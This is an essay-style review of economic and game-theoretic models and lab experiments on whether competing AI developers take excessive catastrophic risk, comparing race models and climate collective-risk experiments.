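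The worked example shows exactly when Barnett's conclusion holds. A company's limit matches society's only if its share of the benefits equals its share of the harm. In the example, the company gets 1/51 of the benefits, about 2 per cent, and bears 1/800,000 of the harm. For the two limits to match, the total benefits of the release would have to reach $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output.

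Barnett's point about benefits is stronger when applied to a particular release. A 0.01 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. About 60 million people die every year, so a release would save as many lives if it led to medical advances that prevented slightly more than 1 per cent of one year's deaths. If it saved more, society would want the release too, and it wouldn't matter that the owners had given the danger too little attention.

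But the alternative to releasing a system now is often to release it later. If a year of further testing would remove most of the risk, society would give up one year of benefits, while the company might lose all its profit to a competitor. Carl Shulman made this argument in a forum reply to Barnett (*All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*). He doubts that most AI companies or governments would want a permanent ban even if they could coordinate, because they think the benefits exceed the costs. But he expects that most company leaders who believe they may build AGI would like to spend a year or two on safety work as they approached it, if they had no rivals. With rivals, each company counts only the risk it adds to the risk the others already create, and being slightly behind can mean bankruptcy.

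Barnett conceded that competition may lead companies to take more risk than they otherwise would, but doubted that the effect is large enough to make AI development meaningfully faster than is best for society. Export controls and tariffs also slow AI down, as future regulation might, and the politicians responsible can win public credit while the delay harms the whole world. This is a fair point about the overall pace, since one policy can be too strict while another is too lax. It is weaker evidence that companies test their systems enough, because a tariff on chips makes AI more expensive without making any particular release safer.

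The objection is stronger for governments than for companies. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people would suffer about 4 per cent of the deaths and might receive a similar share of the benefits. The highest risk it would accept would then be close to the limit for the world as a whole, unless it also wanted to stay ahead of a rival state. Shulman points out that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from racing if they became convinced of the danger and wanted to prioritise it.

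### When people disagree about the danger

Barnett thinks that companies race mainly because they have different beliefs about the risks and benefits, and made the same point in more detail in an earlier exchange. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a guide for donors, compared AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers and banks whose failure endangers the financial system. Barnett answered that the main difficulty is a "knowledge problem": nobody can easily predict the effects of wide, long-term use of AI. Developers may then act unwisely out of ignorance, even with no incentive to act irresponsibly. In Barnett's view, a tax or similar regulation could correct an externality, but ignorance calls for research into how AI will affect the world.

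The worked example helps to tell these problems apart. If the added risk is 0.01 per cent and the owners know it, they still release the system, so better information would change nothing. If the risk is 20 per cent but they believe it is 0.01 per cent, they release it only because they are mistaken about the risk. A company that sincerely put the risk at one in ten million would go ahead even if it had to count every life on Earth, because the expected loss of $800 million would be less than its profit.

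The two problems also make each other worse. The owners in the example would release the system whether the risk was one in a million or 1 per cent, so they have no financial reason to pay for research that would show which it is. Poor knowledge is therefore partly a result of poor incentives. Society would have a very strong reason to fund the research, because the release is worthwhile if the risk is one in a million and terrible if it is 1 per cent.

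Being exposed to a danger does not deter someone who does not believe in it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies cites Thomas Midgley Jr., who poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. But some AI executives acknowledge the danger and continue anyway. Sharpe quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10 to 25 per cent. That is at or above the owners' limit in the example. However, Amodei was estimating the danger from AI as a whole, and a company deciding on one release will be more interested in how much that release adds.

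### "If we don't, someone else will"

A developer that expects a rival to take the same risk anyway has even less reason to hold back. Grace notes that if many people believe others will use misaligned systems enough to destroy humanity in the long run, even those who would never otherwise deploy one have reason to do so. Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* describes the same reasoning inside AI labs, where people add that a rival would act less responsibly.

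Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous system if our company held back. The company's release then adds half as much risk, and the owners' expected cost falls from $1 million to $500,000. The profit is still $1 billion, so the highest risk they would accept roughly doubles, to about 20 per cent. Society's limit stays about the same. The rival would also have provided similar benefits to users, so the release adds half as much benefit as well as half as much danger.

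A developer can justify almost any risk if it believes a rival would be less careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that the winner of a race could release a system it regards as worse than no system at all, if it thought that losing to a rival's system would be even worse.

Bostrom objects in a note that people who say somebody else will do it usually forget about timing. A scientist's work normally brings a discovery at least slightly sooner. If the work made no difference, Bostrom adds, it would be a waste of time and money, and the scientist should stop for that reason. Even a month can matter if a technology is dangerous until people have developed defences against it. If that danger were 0.1 per cent a month, a month's delay would be worth $8 trillion at the values used above, provided it did not also delay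 the defences.

Bostrom's note is a good answer to a scientist who works for the sake of the discovery. It is less effective against a company, which can earn its shareholders a fortune by finishing a week before its rival, even if the public gets the technology at almost the same time and so gains nothing from the company's effort.

Bostrom also says that greater caution by one actor may not help much with a Type-2a vulnerability and would do "basically nothing" for a Type-2b one. This fits an observation in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), drawn from the economist Thomas Schelling, that each actor's restraint achieves less as the number of actors grows, while the temptation stays the same.

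This is consistent with the note about timing. One developer's caution may be very unlikely to decide whether civilization survives and still be worth a great deal, because so much is at stake. If nobody took its place, the company in the example would spare the world an expected loss of $800 billion by cancelling its release, whereas a driver who gives up a car prevents very little harm.

Caution by one side might even backfire. Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down without an international agreement, its lead over China would shrink and both countries would have less time to spare for safety later. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might slow down too, either because it felt less need to hurry or because it had been copying American models. Shulman accepted that China might slow somewhat, but still expected the gap to narrow.

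If developers continue only because others would, they should at least want a rule that stops everyone. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. Barnett similarly argued that if AI companies preferred to slow down together, they would move as fast as they could while lobbying for measures to slow everyone down, but Barnett knew of no such lobbying. The 2026 statement on Clark's website, which the heads of two AI companies signed, is some evidence that this has changed.

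### When developers have reason to cooperate

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, ask what would make it rational for a company to be careful. By cooperation they mean that companies all maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety, while still competing in research. They give five conditions that make it more likely:

- High Trust: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
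- Shared Upside: each gains a lot if they all cooperate.
- Low Exposure: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- Low Advantage: a company gains little by cutting corners while the others are careful.
- Shared Downside: every company does badly if they all cut corners.

In the simplest version, two companies each choose whether to be careful or cut corners. Our company receives *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. If the other company is careful with probability *p*, being careful is the better choice for ours when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

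Suppose two careful companies each receive 10 (*a*), and two that cut corners each receive 2 (*d*). If only one cuts corners, it receives 12 (*c*) and the careful one receives −5 (*b*). Cutting corners is then the better choice whatever the other company does, so both do it and receive 2 instead of 10. If fines or lost customers reduce *c* to 8, being careful is the better choice as long as the company is more than about 78 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. If *b* also rises to 0, because a careful company loses less when its rival cuts corners, it needs to be only more than 50 per cent sure. If *d* falls to 0 as well, any chance that the rival will be careful is enough.

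Even when a catastrophe would kill everyone, companies respond to their own expected losses, and in the worked example the owners' expected loss was only $1 million. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a company will not treat a disaster that would also harm the company as somebody else's problem, but it may still give the danger too little weight.

Trust matters most if the least careful company determines everyone's safety, because being careful then helps only if the rival is careful too. Trust can also break down easily, because a company that sees its rival becoming less trusting has reason to trust that rival less.

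Drug companies also benefit from being fast, but they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. AI companies would have less reason to cut corners if being first brought little advantage, and Askell and colleagues admit that it might not bring much, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

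Companies can also try to regulate themselves. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and shares good practice, and experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

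## What models of competing developers predict

If deploying AI creates a Type-2b vulnerability, the danger should grow with the number of developers, much as warming grows with the number of people who burn fuel. Mathematical models of AI races, built by economists and philosophers, offer a way to check this. They generally imply that rivals take more risk than a single developer would, but their results differ on whether adding a fifth or a tenth rival increases the danger.

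### When only the winner's AI matters

The usual starting point is the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

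Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is 0.01 × *se*/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, because nobody uses the losers' AI. With *n* equal teams, each wins 1/*n* of the time, so the expected loss is 0.01/*n*. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected loss from lowering safety but doesn't change the expected gain.

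The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/*en*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/*en*, or zero if µ is at least *en*. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the probability is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity, *e*, reduces it to zero for two teams but only to 60 per cent for five.

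More teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams expect to win even if they are careful, so only weak teams take risks. With more teams, a weak one is less likely to win. When skill matters much more than corner-cutting (µ = 10, with *e* = 1), the risk falls from about 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. When skill matters less (µ = 1), the risk rises from 67 to 83 per cent.

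If every team's capabilities are public, adding teams always increases the danger. The leading team can be careful only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, and that lead tends to shrink as more teams join.

### When the most reckless developer decides

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every developer ends up with a working system, and safety is again a weakest-link problem. Each of *N* developers chooses how much freedom, *x*, to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI a stronger competitor, but above some unknown level it causes a catastrophe that harms every developer. The probability of catastrophe, *F*, therefore depends only on the highest *x* that any developer chooses.

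If there is no catastrophe, developer *i* wins a prize worth π with probability *x*ᵢ^α divided by the sum of *x*^α over all the developers. The number α measures how decisive a lead is. When α is close to zero the contest is almost a lottery, and when it is very large the strongest developer is almost certain to win. A catastrophe is worth −1, and surviving without the prize is worth 0. The expected payoff is

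(1 − *F*) × (probability of winning) × π − *F*.

A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one can loosen its restrictions and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. In any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all developers therefore choose the same *x*, even if they value the prize differently. The developer that values the prize most determines where they can settle, because it is the first to be tempted to go further, and the others then have to match it.

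For the developers to stop short of complete recklessness, they need a level of *x* at which

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε.

The left side represents the temptation to loosen restrictions a little more and uses the π of the developer that values the prize most. On the right, ε is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when *x* rises by 1 per cent. For example, if that chance falls from 60 to 58.8 per cent, ε is 2, because 1.2 is 2 per cent of 60.

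If π = 0.1 (a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good) and α = 5, the left side is about 0.119 with two developers and 0.045 with ten. Ten developers can therefore hold back at a level of danger where two would keep going. If *F* also rises in proportion to *x*, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 10.6 per cent with two developers, 7.3 per cent with five and 4.3 per cent with ten.

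This is because a small lead adds less to a developer's chance of winning when it has more competitors. When two equal developers compete, one that loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 51.2 per cent. With ten equal developers, the same change raises its chance only from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. The loss it risks hardly changes, because dying is equally bad for a developer however many others die too. In an ordinary pollution problem, by contrast, each polluter suffers less of the damage as more people share it, so extra polluters make each one less careful.

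Polborn proves the result only for a prize worth no more than avoiding the catastrophe (π ≤ 1). If the prize is worth more than that, the formula implies that adding a third developer to a race between two increases the danger. The result also requires that newcomers value the prize no more than the developers already in the race do. If a third developer with π = 0.2 joins two with π = 0.1, the probability of catastrophe rises from 10.6 to about 17 per cent. A larger field is more likely to include a developer that values the prize unusually highly, so in practice adding developers may increase the danger even if the formula is right.

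Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a developer that is careful alone falls behind and makes nobody safer. Polborn cites an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that players in such games would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. Doing so seems easier for two companies that talk to each other than for ten that do not. If α is high enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, no matter how little the developers value the prize.

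### When developers split a fixed pool of resources

Polborn also co-wrote a paper with the opposite result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety reduces the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

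Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power. A single firm with all 100 might use 60 for safety, whereas each of five firms with 20 units might use only 5. If the danger depends on how much safety work the winning firm did, the relevant amount falls from 60 units to 5 when five firms compete.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does so, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

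The critical size also affects what happens when governments restrict computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because firms then have enough for both speed and safety, but in a crowded market it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few firms were racing.

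The two results differ mainly in what a newcomer changes. In Polborn's earlier model, carefulness only reduces a firm's competitive strength, and a newcomer makes a small lead less valuable. In the later model, carefulness uses up resources, and a newcomer divides the industry's resources among more firms, leaving each with less to devote to it. Neither model fully covers a newcomer that brings its own investors and chips, and so adds to the industry's resources instead of dividing them.

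### When every developer adds to the danger

A model by the economist Li Gan comes closer to that case, and to the idea of many small risks adding up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory has its own computing power and chooses how much to spend on making its AI more capable. A laboratory that goes more slowly has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but arriving earlier brings profits sooner and improves the odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all, so each one adds to the risk they all face.

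A laboratory that slows down alone therefore pays the whole cost of its delay but removes only part of the danger. If there are three, it removes about a third of what all three would remove by slowing down together. Gan works out how much safer an extra month across the industry would have to make the world before a racing laboratory would accept its own part of the delay. The answer is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*w*,

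where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *w* is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

In Gan's main example, *r* is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075, and *w* falls from 0.6 with two laboratories to 0.5 with three and about 0.43 with four. A month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added together) by 5.0 percentage points with two laboratories, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. If a common rule bound all the laboratories, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough, because they would lose some time but none would fall behind the others.

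In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent when two laboratories race, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. Under a common rule, it is about 6 per cent. Gan adjusted the model to reproduce the 75 per cent figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results are illustrations of the incentives, not forecasts. When Gan instead assumes a 25 per cent risk with three racing laboratories, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent.

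These calculations assume that adding a laboratory does not by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given pace. Gan also tests the assumption that each laboratory adds its own hazard. With more than three laboratories, the rewards of the contest weaken and each laboratory may slow down, but in every case Gan calculated, the total risk still rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five.

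The table below compares this model with the two simpler ones, using the numbers from the examples above.

| How the developers' risks combine | One developer | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's AI matters | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| The riskiest AI in use decides | 0% | 11% | 7% |
| Risks from all developers add up | 6% | 53% | 81% |

The levels depend on each model's assumptions, so only the changes along each row mean much. In all three rows, the largest increase comes when a single developer gains its first rival. With climate change, a second emitter makes almost no difference. If the models are right, competition between two developers is already dangerous, which fits Type-2a better than Type-2b.

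One developer's restraint also does more to reduce the risk from AI than one driver's restraint does to limit climate change. If one of the three laboratories in Gan's model slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would achieve.

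Gan's model also separates the effect of the contest from that of the ordinary externality. If each laboratory had to count all the danger that its research creates for the other two, but still competed for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. If the prize no longer depended on speed but the externality remained, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. Polluters do not usually win a prize by polluting faster than their neighbours, so a remedy designed for pollution may leave much of an AI race in place.

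Safety requirements have a similar weakness. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe only to about 54 per cent, because the race speeds up as it becomes safer. Publishing every research finding immediately would work much better in the model, because no laboratory could then get ahead. But Gan points out that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also help foreign rivals.

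### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

It seems natural to expect that a large enough danger would eventually stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might make no difference. Two players are developing AGI, and whoever deploys first is the leader. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *q* the system is aligned and worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S* and the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise both players suffer a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are

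leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*), regardless of *D*.

Suppose that deployment costs $10 billion, the system is 90 per cent likely to be aligned, a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, and the winner takes everything. A player will deploy if an aligned system is worth more than about $11 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if an aligned system is worth more than about $122 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because players in it deploy despite expecting a net loss. If the cost of a catastrophe doubles, the lower figure stays the same and the upper one rises to about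 $233 billion, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

A player has more reason to deploy if it thinks its rival is less careful. In the example, a player that considers its own system 90 per cent likely to be aligned and its rival's only 89 per cent would deploy even if the system had no commercial value. The one-point difference is worth $10 billion in avoided losses, which covers the whole cost. Under such beliefs, a greater danger speeds up the race. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of a global catastrophe, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the players' payoffs.

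Tan gives two ways to change them. The first is a liability that falls only on the player who deploys, and so does not cancel out. In a winner-takes-all race, a liability of 2*D* makes the player wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. In the example, this liability of $2 trillion raises the threshold from $11 billion to about $233 billion. Even a liability of $200 billion would triple the threshold to about $33 billion.

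The other way is to share the prize. The share that the loser must receive is

*S*\* = (1 − *q*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*),

which is about 48 per cent in the example. The share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse, because players stop racing only when losing is almost as good as winning. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share out exceptional profits from AI.

The figure of 2*D* is probably too low, because Tan's social planner counts only the losses of the two players. With *n* players, the same reasoning gives a liability of *nD*, and including people outside the race would increase it further. Tan accepts that nobody could put up enough money to cover global ruin, and suggests that developers deposit a smaller sum and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. But in the formula, developers pay the liability only when a system turns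 out to be misaligned. A penalty for deploying without a certificate creates a different incentive, so the right amount would also change.

### When waiting makes deployment safer

Tan's model includes safety research, and *q* rises with time. The danger cancels out when the two payoffs are compared because, if a developer does not deploy now, its rival deploys an equally risky system now. The result changes if holding back means that the rival deploys later.

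Suppose the rival would take another month, and a month of research raises *q* from 90 to 91 per cent. If we hold back, we lose the prize but reduce the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion to us. The threshold for deploying therefore doubles from about $11 billion to $22 billion. It now depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe, even though the delay is only a month. If *D* were ten times larger, the threshold would be about $122 billion.

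*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which waiting makes everyone safer. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily whatever they do. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. If that firm pauses, safety research gradually catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

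When the danger is low, both firms race. At an intermediate level, they might either race or restrain themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. Under restraint, the leading firm goes somewhat beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Faster progress in safety and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain.

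This contradicts the idea that a shared danger cannot deter anyone, although the two models may describe different stages of a race. Tan's model is more convincing for the very end, when a rival is ready and certain to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh describe an earlier stage, when each firm can see the other's actions and respond. Tan also accepts that a player could stop racing for a while if it had reliable evidence that its rival was far from ready, but expects a sprint once the rival gets close.

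The two models of restraint and racing also differ from the first model on the effect of information. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can use information only to judge how much risk it needs to take to win. When firms can react to each other, they can also use information to punish a rival that races ahead.

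A greater danger can make cooperation stable if both players can decide to hold back before the race starts. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two players who each choose between safe development and racing. According to Tan's summary, mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. A player who races alone then gives up a safe outcome for a gain smaller than the expected harm. As in the example based on Askell and colleagues' conditions, each player must still trust the other to be careful.

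Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the geopolitical race could create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on restraint preventing the disaster. An agreement between two developers benefits them much less if a third would cause the disaster anyway. The number of developers may therefore matter mainly because it is harder to get all of them to agree when there are more of them.

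### Voluntary norms in larger groups

AI companies and governments have produced many statements of good practice that nobody can enforce. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni model whether developers in groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20 would follow such norms. Following the norm requires a sacrifice, and if cooperation fails, developers risk a loss. The more successful behaviour spreads through the population over time. Cooperation is more likely when the sacrifice is small, and its likelihood also depends on the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability.

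LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that small, decentralized groups may help sustain cooperation, and that combining many proposals into one could undermine them. This fits Schelling's observation that each actor's restraint achieves less as the number of actors grows. But lasting cooperation within several small groups would not be enough if a single developer outside them could cause a catastrophe.

*To regulate or not* (2019) gives another reason to worry about large groups. In this model, each team either always develops AI safely, always develops it unsafely, or develops it safely as long as others do. A larger group is more likely to include at least one team that is always unsafe, and that team then wins the race. Regulation is therefore necessary under a wider range of conditions when more teams compete.

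### Safety rules along a chain of developers

Developers also depend on each other's work. One company may build a general-purpose model, which a hospital supplier or law firm then adapts. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a generalist and a specialist. The generalist goes first and pays for some level of performance and safety. The specialist can then pay to improve both. The finished product earns more the better it performs and the safer it is, and the two companies share the revenue.

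A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe than no rule at all. Suppose that without a rule the generalist contributes 4 units of safety and the specialist adds 3, for a total of 7. The generalist would like to contribute less, but the specialist would not make up enough of the difference, and the product would earn less. If the law requires the specialist to bring the total to 6, the generalist can cut its contribution to 2 units and rely on the specialist to add the other 4, so the product complies with the law but its total safety falls from 7 to 6.

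Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this way whenever costs are quadratic (each further improvement costs more than the last) and both companies would have invested in performance and safety without regulation. A rule can backfire in this way only if the minimum it sets is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. A rule that applies only to the generalist never backfires in this way.

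Suitable minimum investments in safety for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off. Each would be willing to invest more if it knew that the other would not take advantage by investing less, and the minimums provide that assurance. This result is more hopeful than those about races because the two companies are partners, so the generalist gains when the specialist does well. In a race, a company gains when its rival falls behind.

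The likely lesson for regulators is that they should not place all responsibility on whoever sells the finished product. In the model, companies add safety in stages, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can remove safety that its original developer put in. In that case, a high standard for the generalist would not guarantee a safe product.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

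None of these models can show how dangerous AI is, because each assumes a relation between carelessness and catastrophe. Their conclusions about incentives also depend on that assumption. In Gan's main example, laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition in the model makes them devote that much. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the overall risk at 5 to 10 per cent, but replies that the risk of a full-speed race should be higher, since the overall estimates allow for slower progress. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher.

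The number of developers may also matter less than how much a lead is worth. In Polborn's model with π = 0.1 and two developers, raising α from 3 to 30 increases the probability of catastrophe from about 7 to 42 per cent. Increasing the number of developers from two to ten at α = 30 only halves that probability, to 21 per cent. No one has measured α for AI, and it could change quickly if, for example, customers found it easier to switch between models.

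The models also cover little of the "knowledge problem" that Barnett described. Except in Tan's case of a player that distrusts its rival, the developers in these models mostly agree about the danger and know how it depends on their choices.

Most importantly for Bostrom's definition, the race models cover a few developers and a single catastrophe, not gradual disempowerment, which fits Type-2b best. Polborn suggests that "catastrophe" could also mean the rapid loss of most traditional jobs, but even then, whether it happens depends only on the most reckless developer. LaCroix and Mohseni's model is closer to a commons problem, though its largest group has twenty members.

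## What laboratory experiments show about small contributions to a shared disaster

The models of AI races assume that developers work out what is best for themselves and do it. Experiments can test whether people behave that way when they earn money by adding to a danger they share. Most of the evidence comes from research on climate change, but in two papers published in 2026, people or language models played the role of competing AI developers.

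### Paying to avoid a probable loss

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided 180 students into 30 groups of six. Each student received €40 and played ten rounds, paying €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each round. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. The risk was 90 per cent for ten of the groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest.

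Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, one when it was 50 per cent, and none when it was 10 per cent.

A student who paid a fair share of the target gave up €20 and kept €20. If nobody paid, each student could expect to end up with €4 at a risk of 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. So it was in the own interest of groups facing a 10 per cent risk not to pay. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because everyone in those groups knew the target and would have gained a lot from reaching it. Most of the groups that failed came close.

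Only members of the group could lose money in this game. If bystanders had also lost their savings whenever a group failed, paying could have been worthwhile for the group and bystanders combined even at a 10 per cent risk, but the students would still have had the same financial reason not to pay. AI companies that see a 10 per cent risk as acceptable for themselves may be in a similar position.

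### Not knowing where the danger begins

In Milinski's game the students knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) gave players less information. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold for disaster lay, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no difference.

In a follow-up experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*) measured how the amount of uncertainty affects cooperation. They had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member, including the contributor. If the group contributed too few chips, every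 member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would end up owing money.

Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the computer would draw the number from a range centred on 150, with every number equally likely.

The width of that range determines whether giving one more expensive chip pays. The chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the giver, so the net cost is €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the probability of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to someone who would lose €15. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. Giving breaks even at a width of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In a narrower range, a student who expects the others to do their part is better off doing the same, but in a wider one, each student is better off giving less, whatever the others do.

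| Chips needed | Value to the giver of one more chip in lower risk | Groups out of ten that were sure to avoid the disaster | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Decisive if the group is one short | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Only one of the thirty groups in the three rows below had any chance, and it was 7 per cent. With ten groups in each row, the exact figures are not very reliable, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom three is far too large to be luck.

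The collapse lowered the students' earnings. If everyone in the widest range had contributed every chip, each would have gone home with €30. If everyone gave only the ten cheap chips, a common choice, each went home with €20.

Before the game, each student also proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge to contribute, which everyone could see. When the threshold was well known, students used pledges to tell each other what they were going to do. When it was uncertain, they mostly used them to encourage others to contribute, and many then gave less than they had promised, as the last column shows. This is discouraging for voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, although a company that breaks a public promise risks its reputation and these students did not.

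AI resembles the bottom rows of the table, because nobody knows which model, if any, will be the first dangerous one. Suppose the owners of an AI company would lose $10 billion in a catastrophe, and the next model would earn them $500 million. If the dangerous level is equally likely to be any of the next ten steps in capability, the next model carries a 10 per cent risk, an expected loss of $1 billion, so they stop. If it could equally be any of the next hundred steps, the risk is 1 per cent and the expected loss is $100 million, so they go ahead. If that model proves safe, they face the same choice at the next step, with the dangerous level still ahead of them.

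The AI case is harder than the game in two ways. AI developers disagree about the range and the odds, both of which the students knew exactly. Each chip also brought the group closer to safety, but in a race like the one Polborn models, the developer that goes furthest decides the outcome, so restraint by any of the others achieves nothing.

In theory, a worse disaster could encourage cooperation. If the loss had been €30 instead of €15, the break-even point would have doubled to about 32 chips, so groups facing a range of 20 or 30 would have had reason to cooperate. In Tan's result, the size of the catastrophe cancels out. It matters in this experiment because a player who gives a chip lowers the risk.

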